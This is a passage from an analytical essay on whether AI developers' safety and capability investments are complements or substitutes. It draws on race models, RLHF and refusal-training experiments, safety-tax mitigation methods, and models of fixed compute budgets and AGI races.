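X is model size, D is the amount of fine-tuning data, E is the loss that remains however large X and D are, and K, m and n are positive constants. The multiplicative formula predicted held-out results better overall, although the two formulas were nearly tied when X stood for the amount of pretraining data. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) also finds that the multiplicative formula fits better.

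This formula is compatible with any sign of the interaction between capability and safety investment, so it does not by itself support C = c·g(s). For example, if the removable loss is 1.0 for a small model and 0.5 for a large one, extra data that halves both lowers the loss by 0.5 for the small model and by 0.25 for the large one.

- Measured by loss, the small model gains 0.5 and the large one 0.25, so size and data are substitutes.
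- Measured by the logarithm of removable loss, both gain the same amount, so there is no interaction.
- Measured by one divided by removable loss, the small model goes from 1 to 2 and the large one from 2 to 4, so size and data are complements.

The percentages in Hou and colleagues' experiment and the puzzle scores in Shen and colleagues' depend on the choice of scale in the same way. Only the payoff is measured in money, and a developer's decisions depend on the cross-effect on the payoff. The training evidence is consistent with both forms for RLHF, but the multiplicative form looks more plausible for a developer that improves its reward model along with its main model.

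RLHF could also make the two investments complements without adding any capability. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, safety training, including RLHF, reduces the cost of accidents such as toxic output or unqualified legal advice, and the number of accidents grows in proportion to use. If training saves one cent per query, it is worth $1 million at 100 million queries and $2 million at 200 million. The developer in that model does not choose how much to invest in capability. If it did, and more capability attracted more use, investing in capability would raise the return to safety, at least for a developer that bears the accident costs or can charge its customers for the saving.

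### A race with a shared disaster

The third test is the race model of Jensen and colleagues, in which rivals respond to one another and a disaster can destroy the prize for everyone. Each developer buys computing power at the same unit price, w, and divides it between performance and safety. The paper writes X_p and X_s for the two amounts, which are c and s in the notation used so far. They produce performance, p, and a level of safety, S (a lower-case s in the paper):

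p = B·c^β

S = A·s^α·p^(−θ)

S is the odds that the developer causes no disaster, so S = 9 means a 90 per cent chance. A and B measure productivity, and α and β determine how quickly each output grows with compute. If either exponent is 0.5, quadrupling the compute doubles the corresponding output. If θ is positive, higher performance makes safety harder to achieve. With θ = 1, doubling performance halves the odds of safety unless the developer adds safety compute. If θ is negative, capability has a helpful spillover on safety. Jensen and colleagues suggest that θ could be low or negative where customers value only systems that are also safe, as with self-driving cars.

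Performance determines who wins. Developer i's chance is its share of total performance:

q_i = p_i / (p_1 + … + p_n).

Each developer's own chance of causing no disaster is σ = S/(1 + S). In the main version of the model these risks are independent, so the chance P that nobody causes a disaster is the product of all the σs. With the prize set to 1 and d for a developer's loss from a disaster, its payoff is

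π = P·q − (1 − P)·d − w(c + s).

If two identical developers have σ = 0.9 and d = 1, the chance of no disaster is 0.81. Each expects to gain 0.405 from the prize and lose 0.19 from disasters, which leaves 0.215 before it pays for compute.

Jensen and colleagues could not solve the model with algebra, so they had a computer adjust each developer's choices in response to the others' until no developer gained from a further change. They repeated this for many parameter values. Their claims therefore describe patterns in the cases they tried and have no general proof.

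When developers are identical, a higher price of compute makes a safe outcome more likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β. In the paper's example, α and β are both 0.5, so the threshold is θ = 1. This condition follows from how the odds of safety change when a developer scales both uses of compute, c and s, in the same proportion. Doubling both multiplies the odds by 2^(α − θβ). With θ = 2, that is about 0.71, so a developer that expands both uses becomes more dangerous, and more expensive compute improves safety. With θ = 0.5, it is about 1.19, and more expensive compute makes a disaster more likely. Jensen's plain-language summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, concludes that more expensive compute is likely to improve safety if safety research will need a growing share of compute as systems advance.

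### When the two uses of compute are complements

The compute-price claim is about risk. Jensen and colleagues do not work out whether c and s are complements for a single developer, but the answer follows from their payoff. Hold the rivals' choices fixed and let k be the chance that none of them causes a disaster. The developer's payoff is then

π = kσ(q + d) − d − w(c + s).

Proportional changes keep the algebra short. Raising s by a small proportion adds kασ(1 − σ)(q + d) to the payoff, before costs, per unit of proportional change. Raising c in the same way changes q by βq(1 − q) and σ by −θβσ(1 − σ). Applying the second change to the first expression gives

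π_cs = [kαβσ(1 − σ) / (cs)] · [q(1 − q) − θ(1 − 2σ)(q + d)].

The first bracket is always positive, so the two investments are complements when

q(1 − q) > θ(1 − 2σ)(q + d).

The left side reflects the prize, which is more worth protecting when performance is better. The right side reflects how performance changes the effect of safety compute. A given proportional increase in S raises the probability of safety most when σ is one half, and hardly at all when safety is nearly certain.

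If a developer will probably avoid disaster, σ is above one half and 1 − 2σ is negative. A positive θ then strengthens complementarity, because better performance creates new danger for safety compute to reduce. A helpful spillover weakens complementarity in this case, because a system that becomes safer as it improves leaves less risk for safety compute to remove. The difficulty of securing stronger systems works against complementarity only when the developer is more likely than not to cause a disaster.

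If q = 0.5, σ = 0.9 and d = 0, the condition becomes 0.25 > −0.4θ, so c and s are complements as long as θ is above −0.625. A helpful spillover larger than 0.625 makes them substitutes. With a spillover of exactly 0.625, doubling performance would raise the odds of safety by 54 per cent, from 9 to about 13.9, with no extra safety compute.

The next table shows, in dollars, what the developer gains from safety work that raises S by 10 per cent, before and after its own performance rises by 10 per cent. It assumes a prize of $1 billion and a rival that never causes a disaster.

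| Effect of performance on safety | Value of the safety work before | Value after |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, θ = 1 | $4.13 million | $4.67 million |
| None, θ = 0 | $4.13 million | $4.33 million |
| Helpful, θ = −0.625 | $4.13 million | $4.12 million |
| Helpful, θ = −1 | $4.13 million | $4.00 million |

The threshold depends on the developer's position. For a leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning, a helpful spillover of 0.25 is enough to make safety and capability substitutes, since the leader has little more of the prize to gain. A developer that would lose as much from a disaster as it would gain from winning (d = 1) has a threshold of about 0.21 when q is 0.5. Jensen and colleagues also consider a version in which only the winner can cause a disaster. The condition is then 1 − q > θ(1 − 2σ), which does not depend on the size of the disaster loss.

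Complementarity does not determine how the compute price affects risk. When α = β = 0.5, q = 0.5, σ = 0.9 and d = 0, the two investments are complements at both θ = 0 and θ = 2. But by Jensen and colleagues' rule, a higher compute price makes a safe outcome less likely at θ = 0 and more likely at θ = 2.

The spillover in this model runs from capability to safety, whereas the third premise is about RLHF, where safety work improves capability. A small extension reverses the direction. Let safety compute raise performance directly, so that p = B·c^β·s^γ with γ positive, and set θ to zero. The same steps show that c and s are complements when

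α(1 − σ) > γ(2q − 1).

The right side is zero or negative for any developer whose chance of winning is one half or less, so no spillover of this form can make its two investments substitutes. A leader's investments can easily become substitutes. With q = 0.8, σ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, the threshold for γ is about 0.083, at which doubling safety compute raises performance by only 6 per cent.

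## What RLHF and other alignment training do to capability

The second premise of the sceptical argument is that RLHF and similar alignment training raise capability. Experiments since 2022 suggest that whether they do depends on the kind of training and on what counts as capability. Training a model to give answers that people prefer makes it much more useful to customers but barely changes its exam scores. Training it to refuse dangerous requests often makes it worse at mathematics and at following instructions, although newer methods avoid much of the loss.

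### RLHF on early language models

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3, which it had trained only to predict text, into a family of assistants called InstructGPT. A team of 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers and ranked the models' answers. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters on the examples, then used the rankings for RLHF.

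The contractors preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT model to those of the largest GPT-3 model, which has more than 100 times as many parameters. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85 per cent of the time, or 71 per cent when GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions. The final stage of training took less than 2 per cent of the compute that OpenAI had used to pretrain GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, more alignment work was a better use of money than a larger model. This conclusion compares the returns to safety and capability investment, but does not establish how either return changes when the other investment grows.

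The same training lowered scores on several public tests. The largest model's score on SQuADv2, a reading test, fell from 69.75 to 51.95, and its score for translating French into English fell from 39.93 to 26.58. To recover the losses, OpenAI mixed some of the original pretraining text into the reinforcement learning. The reading score returned to 69.93 and the translation score to 36.76, but the mixing doubled the training time, so part of the alignment tax took the form of extra compute instead of lost capability.

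InstructGPT also shows how hard it is to decide what belongs in a safety budget. The contractors' instructions put helpfulness first. The trained models wrote about 25 per cent less toxic text than GPT-3 when the prompt asked them to be respectful, but much more when it asked for toxic text. Much of this "alignment" spending therefore went toward making the model do what its user wants, whether or not that is safe.

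Anthropic also trained for harmlessness. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected two sets of comparisons. In one, workers asked for help with ordinary tasks and chose the more helpful of two answers. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful answers and marked the more harmful one. RLHF on both sets lowered the small models' average score on seven standard tests. The scores of the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters rose when the prompt contained no worked examples and did not change when it did.

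Bai and colleagues call these gains "alignment bonuses", but feedback on helpfulness and feedback on harmlessness had opposing effects. Workers who judged only helpfulness preferred models that Anthropic had trained on helpfulness alone to models trained on both. The helpfulness data therefore probably produced most of the gains, while the harmlessness data offset some of them.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares a much stronger model, GPT-4, before and after RLHF. Its average score on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams rose from 73.7 to 74.0 per cent. Individual scores changed more, with the quantitative part of the Graduate Record Examination rising from 57.5 to 67.5 per cent and SAT mathematics falling from 91.4 to 86.2 per cent. The comparison leaves out free-response questions because the model before RLHF is bad at following instructions, which would have made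 the comparison unfair. But following instructions is a large part of what customers pay for. RLHF seems to have added little knowledge to GPT-4, and the InstructGPT results suggest that it mainly improves what the previous section called usable capability.

### Refusal training and the safety tax

Since 2025, much of the research has been about *reasoning models*, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 harmful questions with suitable refusals. It tried two datasets. One paired each question with a short, fixed thought and an immediate refusal, and the other, SafeChain, contained long reasoning. The table gives the model's average score on three mathematics and science tests, and the share of harmful questions it answered harmfully.

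| Stage of training | Reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After reasoning training and short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After reasoning training and SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on the short refusals made the model safe but left it worse at reasoning than it was before reasoning training. Training on SafeChain lowered its reasoning score by only 7 points, but the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the questions. The procedure was crude because it trained the model only on refusals, and a commercial developer would probably mix in ordinary tasks. The SafeChain paper had reported that its data improved reasoning on some tests, but Huang and colleagues could not reproduce this.

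Training for helpfulness can also cause such losses. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, compared several training methods on two open models. One method, direct preference optimization, trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. When the pairs ranked answers by safety, the score of Llama 3 8B on school mathematics fell from 75.4 to 62.6 per cent. When they ranked answers by helpfulness, it fell further, to 60.0 per cent, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded on one test rose from 1.4 to 37.4 per cent. The other model, Qwen2.5 7B, lost less than two points on mathematics in either case, so some models are much more fragile than others.

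### Methods that avoid most of the loss

A training step moves a model's parameters in the direction that most reduces its errors on the training examples. If the examples are about safety, the step may also disturb parameters that the model needs for other work. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, remove the part of each step that does this. They first use a few hundred ordinary examples to find directions that matter for general ability. If g is the safety step and the columns of U are those directions, at right angles to one another and of length one, the model takes the step

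g − U(Uᵀg).

In two dimensions, if the safety step is (3, 4) and the protected direction is (1, 0), the model moves by (0, 4). The guarantee holds only for small steps and for the abilities that the ordinary examples cover.

Sun and colleagues tested this correction on Qwen2.5 7B with two stages of safety training. The model's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 64.3 to 51.9 without the correction but only to 64.0 with it. The corrected model also scored slightly higher on a test of refusing harmful requests, but its general knowledge score was 70.6 instead of 72.1. In a one-stage version, the correction lengthened training from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes, which was still faster than mixing in ordinary data.

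Niu and colleagues use a similar projection with reinforcement learning. Their training reduced the share of harmful requests that Qwen2.5 7B answered in one test from 13.8 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The model's score on a set of mathematics problems stayed at about 75 per cent, whereas an older method, SafeRLHF, cut it to 44.6 per cent. However, their training lowered Llama 3 8B's win rate on a test of instruction following by about three points.

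Another approach is to train the model on its own answers. Huang and colleagues suspected that safety examples do less harm when they resemble what the model would have written, because SafeChain hardly affected a DeepSeek model when a larger model from the same family had produced the data. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea by giving a frozen copy of the model an extra safety instruction and using it as a teacher. The model being trained writes its own answers without that instruction, and the training moves its probabilities for each next word towards the teacher's.

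Fu and colleagues found that the two copies differed most in the first ten or so words, where openers such as "Sure" and "Here" commit the model to complying. Ordinary fine-tuning spreads its corrections over the whole answer and may disturb reasoning unrelated to safety. Across five models with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters, their method balanced safety and reasoning better than two alternatives did, and the smallest models improved most.

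Another remedy is to average the model's parameters from before and after alignment. An earlier study of RLHF found this the best of several methods, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025). *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites work that reduced capability loss by shortening the reasoning in the safety examples, and a method that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, concludes that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together and not assume that a loss is unavoidable.

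The second premise is therefore too general. It holds for preference training for helpfulness on large models, but refusal training usually reduces capability. A careful developer can bring that loss close to zero with extra compute and research. Most of the evidence on these newer methods comes from open models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, far smaller than the leading commercial systems.

### Safety reasoning, interpretability and evaluation

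Some developers train models to reason about safety rules before deciding whether to answer. Capability and safety might then support each other, since a model that reasons better could also apply the rules better. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compares 32 models and attributes the safety of the top three, two from OpenAI and one from Alibaba's Qwen series, to their built-in reasoning. But those models also differ from the others in their data, their developers and the rest of their training. When Huang and colleagues held the base model fixed, reasoning training raised the share of harmful answers.

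More reasoning may also contribute less to safety than it appears to. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) finds that a model's choice to refuse or comply is largely fixed at the start of its reasoning, and that later reasoning often has little influence on it. This fits Fu and colleagues' finding that the first few words of an answer matter most.

Interpretability research, which studies how a model works internally, and safety evaluation do not change the model, so they can affect capability only through what the developer learns. For example, the word-by-word analysis by Fu and colleagues led them to a training method that sacrifices less reasoning ability. Interpretability could also help a capability team find out why a model fails at arithmetic. An evaluation that shows a model ignoring its instructions is useful to both safety and capability teams. This spillover is hard to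 measure because it depends on who reads the findings and what they do next, and it may appear only in a later model.

### Four-cell comparisons

Most of these experiments compare one model before and after training. *SAVeR²* (2026), which proposes another method for avoiding the safety tax, defines the tax as the drop in a model's reasoning score from its level before safety training. That drop is a spillover, or C_s in the previous section's notation. Estimating how alignment training changes the return to capability requires four test scores, from a weaker and a stronger model, each with and without the training. Subtracting the weaker model's change from the stronger model's change then estimates the sign of C_cs, as in the tables for Companies A and B but with test scores in place of money.

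Ouyang and colleagues published the scores needed for such a comparison but did not make it. The next table makes it for their smallest and largest models on the four tests where they noted the main losses. The model chooses the most plausible continuation of a text in HellaSwag and answers questions about a passage, often involving arithmetic, in DROP. All the prompts included worked examples.

| Change in score | RLHF alone: 1.3B | RLHF alone: 175B | Difference | With pretraining text: 1.3B | With pretraining text: 175B | Difference |
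|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | −2.0 | −3.2 | −1.2 | +0.9 | +2.9 | +2.0 |
| SQuADv2 | −10.75 | −17.80 | −7.05 | −0.53 | +0.18 | +0.71 |
| DROP | −3.82 | −7.49 | −3.67 | −1.54 | −1.93 | −0.39 |
| French to English | −9.72 | −13.35 | −3.63 | −3.70 | −3.17 | +0.53 |

RLHF alone hurt the larger model more than the smaller one on all four tests, which makes model size and RLHF substitutes. Once OpenAI mixed in pretraining text, the larger model's change in score minus the smaller model's was positive on three of the four. The models and the human feedback were the same, so the cross-effect depended on the training recipe. The results were less consistent on the other four tests, which OpenAI ran with worked examples. Across all eight tests, mixing in pretraining text raised the difference on seven, but it was then positive on four and negative on four, and some of the differences are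 tiny.

As with the measures of loss in the previous section, whether larger models lose more can depend on how the researcher expresses the score. Sun and colleagues give IFEval scores for Qwen2.5 models of several sizes. Ordinary safety fine-tuning lowered the 0.5-billion-parameter model's score from 22.55 to 17.19 and the 7-billion-parameter model's from 64.33 to 57.30. The larger model lost more points (7.03, compared with 5.36) but a smaller share of its original score (about 11%, compared with 24%).

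| Measure of the loss | 0.5B model | 7B model | Implied relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points lost | 5.36 | 7.03 | Substitutes |
| Share of the original score lost | 23.8% | 10.9% | Complements |
| Rise in the shortfall from 100 | 6.9% | 19.7% | Substitutes |

Which of the three measures is correct depends on the purpose. A customer who needs a certain number of tasks done may care about the points, while one who has to check every mistake may care about the shortfall.

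If training *lowers* the weaker model's score and *raises* the stronger model's, the effect on the stronger model minus the effect on the weaker one is positive on any scale where a higher score is better. The same is true of revenue, as long as it rises with the score, which addresses the problem that test scores are not money. The developer would still have to subtract the cost of the extra compute needed to train the larger model.

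Bai and colleagues found this pattern on tests without worked examples, which is the best evidence here that RLHF and model size are complements. They caution that Anthropic collected its feedback on answers from 52-billion-parameter models, so the data may have suited those models best. They also found, consistent with complementarity, that making harmlessness ten times as important in training a preference model reduced its accuracy about helpfulness by 7.4 per cent when the model had 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5 per cent when it had 52 billion.

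*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) reports the opposite pattern when comparing GPT-3 and InstructGPT on removing offensive words from a sentence. InstructGPT did better at about 1.3 billion parameters, with 2.5 per cent correct against 1.1, but worse at about 6.7 billion, with 5.4 per cent against 8.7. Size and alignment training are therefore substitutes in this case, whatever scale is used to measure performance. The result deserves less weight than an average over seven tests because it comes from a single narrow task on which the small models almost always failed.

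The loss in capability also depends on the kind of safety data. Huang and colleagues trained two other reasoning models besides s1.1-32B. The weakest of the three, LIMO, scored 49.5 per cent on a difficult science test before safety training, compared with 58.6 per cent for s1.1-32B. Training on short refusals lowered s1.1-32B's score by 23.2 points and LIMO's by 14.6. Training on SafeChain lowered them by 7.1 and 8.1 points, a difference of only about two questions on the test.

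The comparisons so far concern capability scores, but a developer also gains from the safety that the training produces. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, safety training with short refusals reduced s1.1-32B's rate of harmful answers by 59.6 percentage points. The weaker model it was built from had a rate of only 16.7%, so the same training could have reduced that rate by at most 16.7 points, which is 42.9 points less. If harmful answers lower the developer's payoff, this effect makes the two investments complements even when safety training lowers capability. The payoff in the previous section, R(C) + V(s) − c − s, omits this effect because V depends only on safety investment.

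Honesty scores also suggest that larger models gain more from RLHF. TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite popular misconceptions. In one version of the test run by Ouyang and colleagues, RLHF without pretraining text raised the share of true answers from 31.2 to 54.6 per cent for the smallest model and from 28.4 to 75.5 per cent for the largest. Bai and colleagues also found that the benefit on this test grew with model size. The result depends on the prompt, however. When Ouyang and colleagues told the models to say "I have no comment" if unsure, and counted only answers that were both true and informative, the smallest model gained more than the largest.

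### The dispute over RLHF's side effects

In early 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT, AI safety researchers argued about whether work on RLHF had made the world safer. Its defenders, including one of the people who had led the work at OpenAI, said its commercial effect was modest because fine-tuning on good example dialogues worked nearly as well and companies would have adopted RLHF eventually. They also argued that safety researchers were a small part of the field and were not trying to speed it up, so their accidental contribution to capability should be small too. One defender guessed that his own work between 2017 and 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

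The defenders also thought RLHF helped later alignment research. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, use many of the same techniques. Researchers can learn more about how such training fails once they have a working version. If safety researchers had held RLHF back, people might have underestimated what models could do, and investment might have grown more suddenly later.

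Critics replied that ChatGPT's success had drawn a lot of money into AI and set off a race between Google and Microsoft. They saw RLHF as almost the only important difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and one critic put its effect at about $10 billion of extra investment in capability. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its launch. The defenders credited this success more to the free, simple chat interface, a stronger underlying model, and several years of progress that the public hadn't noticed.

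The two sides were closer than they first seemed. The critic estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, which would make an extra $10 billion an increase of 2 to 5 per cent. The defender was willing to accept an increase of that size and thought it might bring advanced AI forward by one or two weeks. They still disagreed about how much of the money would go towards the most dangerous systems and how much of the effect was due to RLHF. Neither side based its estimate on a controlled comparison. Shortly before ChatGPT, OpenAI released two similar models, one trained with RLHF and one with supervised fine-tuning, but they may also have differed in their pretraining data.

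The critics' account bears on the third premise of the sceptical argument, that a spillover breaks complementarity. If RLHF made strong models easier to sell, and companies responded by spending more on them, then capability and alignment investment were complements. A company that treated RLHF as a replacement for larger models would have spent less. Much of the new money came from rivals and new companies, so this history does not establish whether the two were complements within any single developer. It does fit poorly with the idea that alignment work which improves capability must displace capability investment.

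Other researchers look for methods with a negative alignment tax, which make a system more capable as well as safer. Competition between companies would then encourage safety work instead of discouraging it. Ouyang and colleagues make a milder version of this argument, warning that developers might not adopt a technique with a high alignment tax. Bai and colleagues see little reason to release a model without alignment training when the trained version is easier to use.

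Critics object that a method can be popular because it makes AI more profitable while doing little about the worst dangers. RLHF discourages actions that human raters recognize as bad, and a more capable system might do harm that they do not recognize. Supporters accept that RLHF does not solve this problem, but answer that companies will build stronger systems regardless, and that without such training those systems would readily explain how to make weapons. The disagreement is partly about what would have happened without RLHF, which spillover measurements cannot show.

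### Capability externalities and safetywashing

Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika, in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), propose judging safety research by whether it improves the balance between safety and general capability. By this standard, a method that makes a model slightly safer and much more capable does badly. They call the unwanted gains *capability externalities*, since the effects fall on people outside the project. Of the two kinds of feedback that Anthropic collected, harmlessness data would probably pass, because it reduces harmful answers and makes the model somewhat less helpful, while helpfulness data would be harder to justify.

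This tests only for spillover, so a project can pass and still lead a developer to invest more in capability. In the race model of the previous section, safety compute could raise the return to performance without directly affecting performance, because it protected the prize. A funder who selects projects with no capability externalities can therefore limit what the research itself adds to capability, but not how the developer responds.

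*Safetywashing* (Richard Ren and colleagues, 2024) compared the safety and capability scores of dozens of models and found that many safety benchmarks were highly correlated with general capability and training compute. A company could therefore train a larger model, get a higher safety score, and present ordinary capability progress as progress on safety, which is what the title refers to. The paper recommends benchmarks that can distinguish safety progress from capability progress.

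The correlation between capability and safety scores can depend on how developers trained the models in the sample. In the TruthfulQA results of Ouyang and colleagues, the scores of models without alignment training did not rise steadily with size, and the middle-sized model did worst, at 22.0 per cent. After RLHF without pretraining text mixed in, the scores did rise with size. A study of the RLHF models alone would therefore find that truthfulness grows with capability. That correlation partly reflects how alignment training interacts with size, so a regulator who dismissed the benchmark as just a measure of capability would overlook what the training contributed.

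If a developer can raise its safety score on such a benchmark by building a larger model, a subsidy tied to that score also rewards capability investment directly, like the policies in the earlier examples that raised the returns to both choices. The result that a safety subsidy cannot lower safety investment would then no longer apply.

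## Fixed budgets and release rules

The cross-effect predicts how a safety subsidy changes capability investment only when a developer can change each investment separately. With a fixed stock of computing power, it must give up some of one to get more of the other. If a rule lets it release a stronger model only with more safety work, it must raise both together. Either constraint can determine whether the subsidy raises or lowers capability investment, even when the cross-effect alone would predict the opposite.

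### A fixed pool of compute or staff

Suppose a developer has B units of compute to divide between capability (c) and safety (s), so c + s can be at most B. As with the earlier $220 million spending cap, the allocations within this limit do not form a sublattice, so Topkis's theorem does not apply even if the payoff is supermodular.

A fixed budget can make a safety subsidy reduce capability investment even when the two investments are complements, as they are for Company A. Suppose cheaper compute adds $4 million to the company's payoff from high capability, so that its best choice is high capability and low safety, (200, 20). If the government pays half of all safety spending, the company moves to (200, 40), for a payoff of $71 million. But if it can spend at most $220 million in total, it can't choose (200, 40). Its remaining options are worth $60 million at (100, 20), $62 million at (200,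 20) and $64 million at (100, 40), so it chooses (100, 40) and halves its capability investment.

When c and s vary smoothly and the developer always uses the whole pool, every extra unit of safety takes exactly one unit from capability. The revealed-preference argument holds for any feasible set, so a safety subsidy cannot lower safety, and here that means it cannot raise capability. Substituting c = B − s into the payoff gives the size of the shift:

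ds/dt = −dc/dt = 1 / (2π_cs − π_cc − π_ss).

Suppose π_cc = π_ss = −2. One unit of subsidy then moves half a unit of compute from capability to safety if the cross-effect is −1, and a sixth of a unit if it is +1. Compute moves toward safety in both cases, but less of it moves when the investments are complementary, because the developer loses more from an imbalance between them.

A cash subsidy can let a developer with a fixed money budget add safety work without cutting capability spending by the same amount. Company A has $220 million and initially spends $200 million on capability and $20 million on safety. If it can immediately use a 25 per cent credit on safety spending, $40 million of safety work costs it $30 million, and capability spending falls by $10 million to $190 million. If it raised safety work to only $25 million, it could spend slightly more on capability than before. A one-for-one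 trade between safety and capability fits chips and experienced researchers better than money, since a developer cannot quickly buy more of either.

Most companies also use compute to serve customers. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models laboratories that each set aside a fixed share of compute for safety, choose a share for capability research, and use the rest to serve customers. A larger safety share could then reduce the compute available for customers without affecting capability research. Which use a real company would cut depends on how much each one earns.

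### When the developer can buy more

A developer that can raise money or rent chips has no hard cap, but each additional unit may cost more than the last. Let G(c, s) be its payoff before it pays for resources, and let k be the rate at which the cost of one more unit rises as the total, c + s, grows. The cross-effect on its payoff after costs is

π_cs = G_cs − k.

Extra safety work makes the next unit of capability more expensive, so the two are complements only if G_cs is larger than k. The same is true if the company takes compute from customers, starting with the least profitable ones, because each further cut then loses it more profit.

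Each entry in the table is the change in investment per unit of safety subsidy, calculated from the earlier formulas for a developer with G_cc = G_ss = −2 and G_cs = +1.

| How fast costs rise (k) | Capability | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (constant cost) | +0.33 | +0.67 |
| 0.5 | +0.08 | +0.42 |
| 1 | 0 | +0.33 |
| 3 | −0.10 | +0.24 |
| Fixed pool | −0.17 | +0.17 |

A fixed pool is the limit as k becomes very large. The same company could therefore cut capability research in the first months of a subsidy, when it has only the chips it owns, and raise it above the original level once it can order more. In Gan's scenario, installed compute doubles every six months, so a laboratory could soon expand safety research without shrinking capability research. The trade-off remains because the new chips are scarce too, so capability research may grow every year and still be smaller than it would have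 been without the subsidy.

### What a larger budget does

A government can also give a developer more to work with, for example by granting it time on a public supercomputer. A developer with a fixed pool divides it so that the last unit earns the same in either use, π_c = π_s. Keeping the two equal as B grows gives

dc/dB = (π_cs − π_ss) / M

ds/dB = (π_cs − π_cc) / M

where M = 2π_cs − π_cc − π_ss, which is positive at a well-behaved maximum. Both investments grow if each has diminishing returns and the cross-effect is not negative. Those conditions are sufficient, and mild substitutes often grow together as well. With π_cc = −1 and π_ss = −4, a cross-effect of +1 sends 71 per cent of the new compute to capability and 29 per cent to safety. At −1.5, capability grows by 1.25 units for each new unit of compute, because the developer also takes a quarter of a unit away from safety.

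In *The Comparative Statics of Constrained Optimization Problems*, Quah proves a general version that needs no derivatives. The usual method takes one choice from the small budget and one from the large, and compares them with their maximum and minimum. The maximum usually exceeds even the large budget, so Quah replaces the rectangle that these four points form with a slanted parallelogram whose corners are all within budget.

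Suppose a developer with 200 units spends 150 on capability and 50 on safety, written (150, 50). If its budget then grows to 220, it has no reason to cut capability and choose (100, 120). Under the old budget, it preferred (150, 50) to (100, 100), so moving 50 units from safety to capability was worthwhile. Under the new budget, the same move leads from (100, 120) to (150, 70), and safety is 20 units higher both before and after the move. Complementarity makes the extra capability worth at least as much as before, and diminishing returns make the loss of 50 units of safety matter less. The developer therefore still does better with (150, 70) than with (100, 120).

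This argument used diminishing returns to safety but not to capability. Quah's method, called directional comparative statics, handles one choice at a time. It requires complementarity and diminishing returns to *safety* to predict that capability will rise, and complementarity and diminishing returns to capability to predict that safety will. Likewise, the sign of dc/dB in the formulas depends on π_ss.

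### More resources in a race

Even if both investments grow with the budget, risk may rise or fall. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Speed improves a firm's chance of arriving first, while safety reduces the chance of an existential catastrophe but slows arrival. In the model, when a fixed pool of industry resources is split among more firms, they put a larger share of it into speed, which raises the chance of catastrophe once AGI arrives.

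The model also has a critical number of firms. Each firm expects to gain from the arrival of AGI when there are fewer firms than this, and expects to lose but races anyway when there are more. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the chance of doom at arrival changes sign at the critical number.

A small model, built here for illustration and not taken from the paper, reproduces these results and shows why the sign can change there. Each of n firms has R units of resources and puts a share z into speed and the rest into safety. Its chance of reaching AGI in a given year is Rz. If it gets there first, the chance of doom is also z, so a firm that spends everything on speed would certainly cause doom. The winner gets a prize of 1 if all goes well, and every firm loses L if it does not. Firms discount the future at a rate δ per year. Firm i's expected payoff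 is then

u_i = [z_i(1 − z_i) − L(z_1² + … + z_n²)] / (δ/R + z_1 + … + z_n).

The numerator contains the firm's own chance of a safe win and the harm from doom caused by any firm. The denominator accounts for the wait until AGI arrives. A larger R means AGI arrives sooner, so firms discount its effects less and δ/R is smaller.

When firm i raises its own z_i slightly, the numerator changes at the rate 1 − 2(1 + L)z_i and the denominator grows at the rate 1. At the best choice the ratio stops rising, which requires the first rate to equal the payoff itself. With identical firms, this gives

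z = (1 − u) / (2 + 2L).

The chance of doom is therefore lower when firms expect a higher payoff. More resources bring AGI closer, which magnifies the payoff they expect, whether positive or negative. If it is positive, firms become more careful. If it is negative, they become less careful because the shorter delay protects them less from the expected loss. The payoff is zero when n = 2 + 1/L, which is three firms if a firm would lose as much from doom as it would gain from winning.

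The next table uses L = 1 and a discount rate of 5 per cent. A firm that put everything into speed would take an average of ten years to reach AGI with small budgets (R = 0.1) and two years with large ones (R = 0.5).

| Firms | Each firm's expected gain when AGI arrives (small budgets) | Chance of doom: small budgets | Chance of doom: large budgets | Average wait: small budgets | Average wait: large budgets |
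|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.15 | 23.2% | 21.4% | 21.6 years | 4.7 years |
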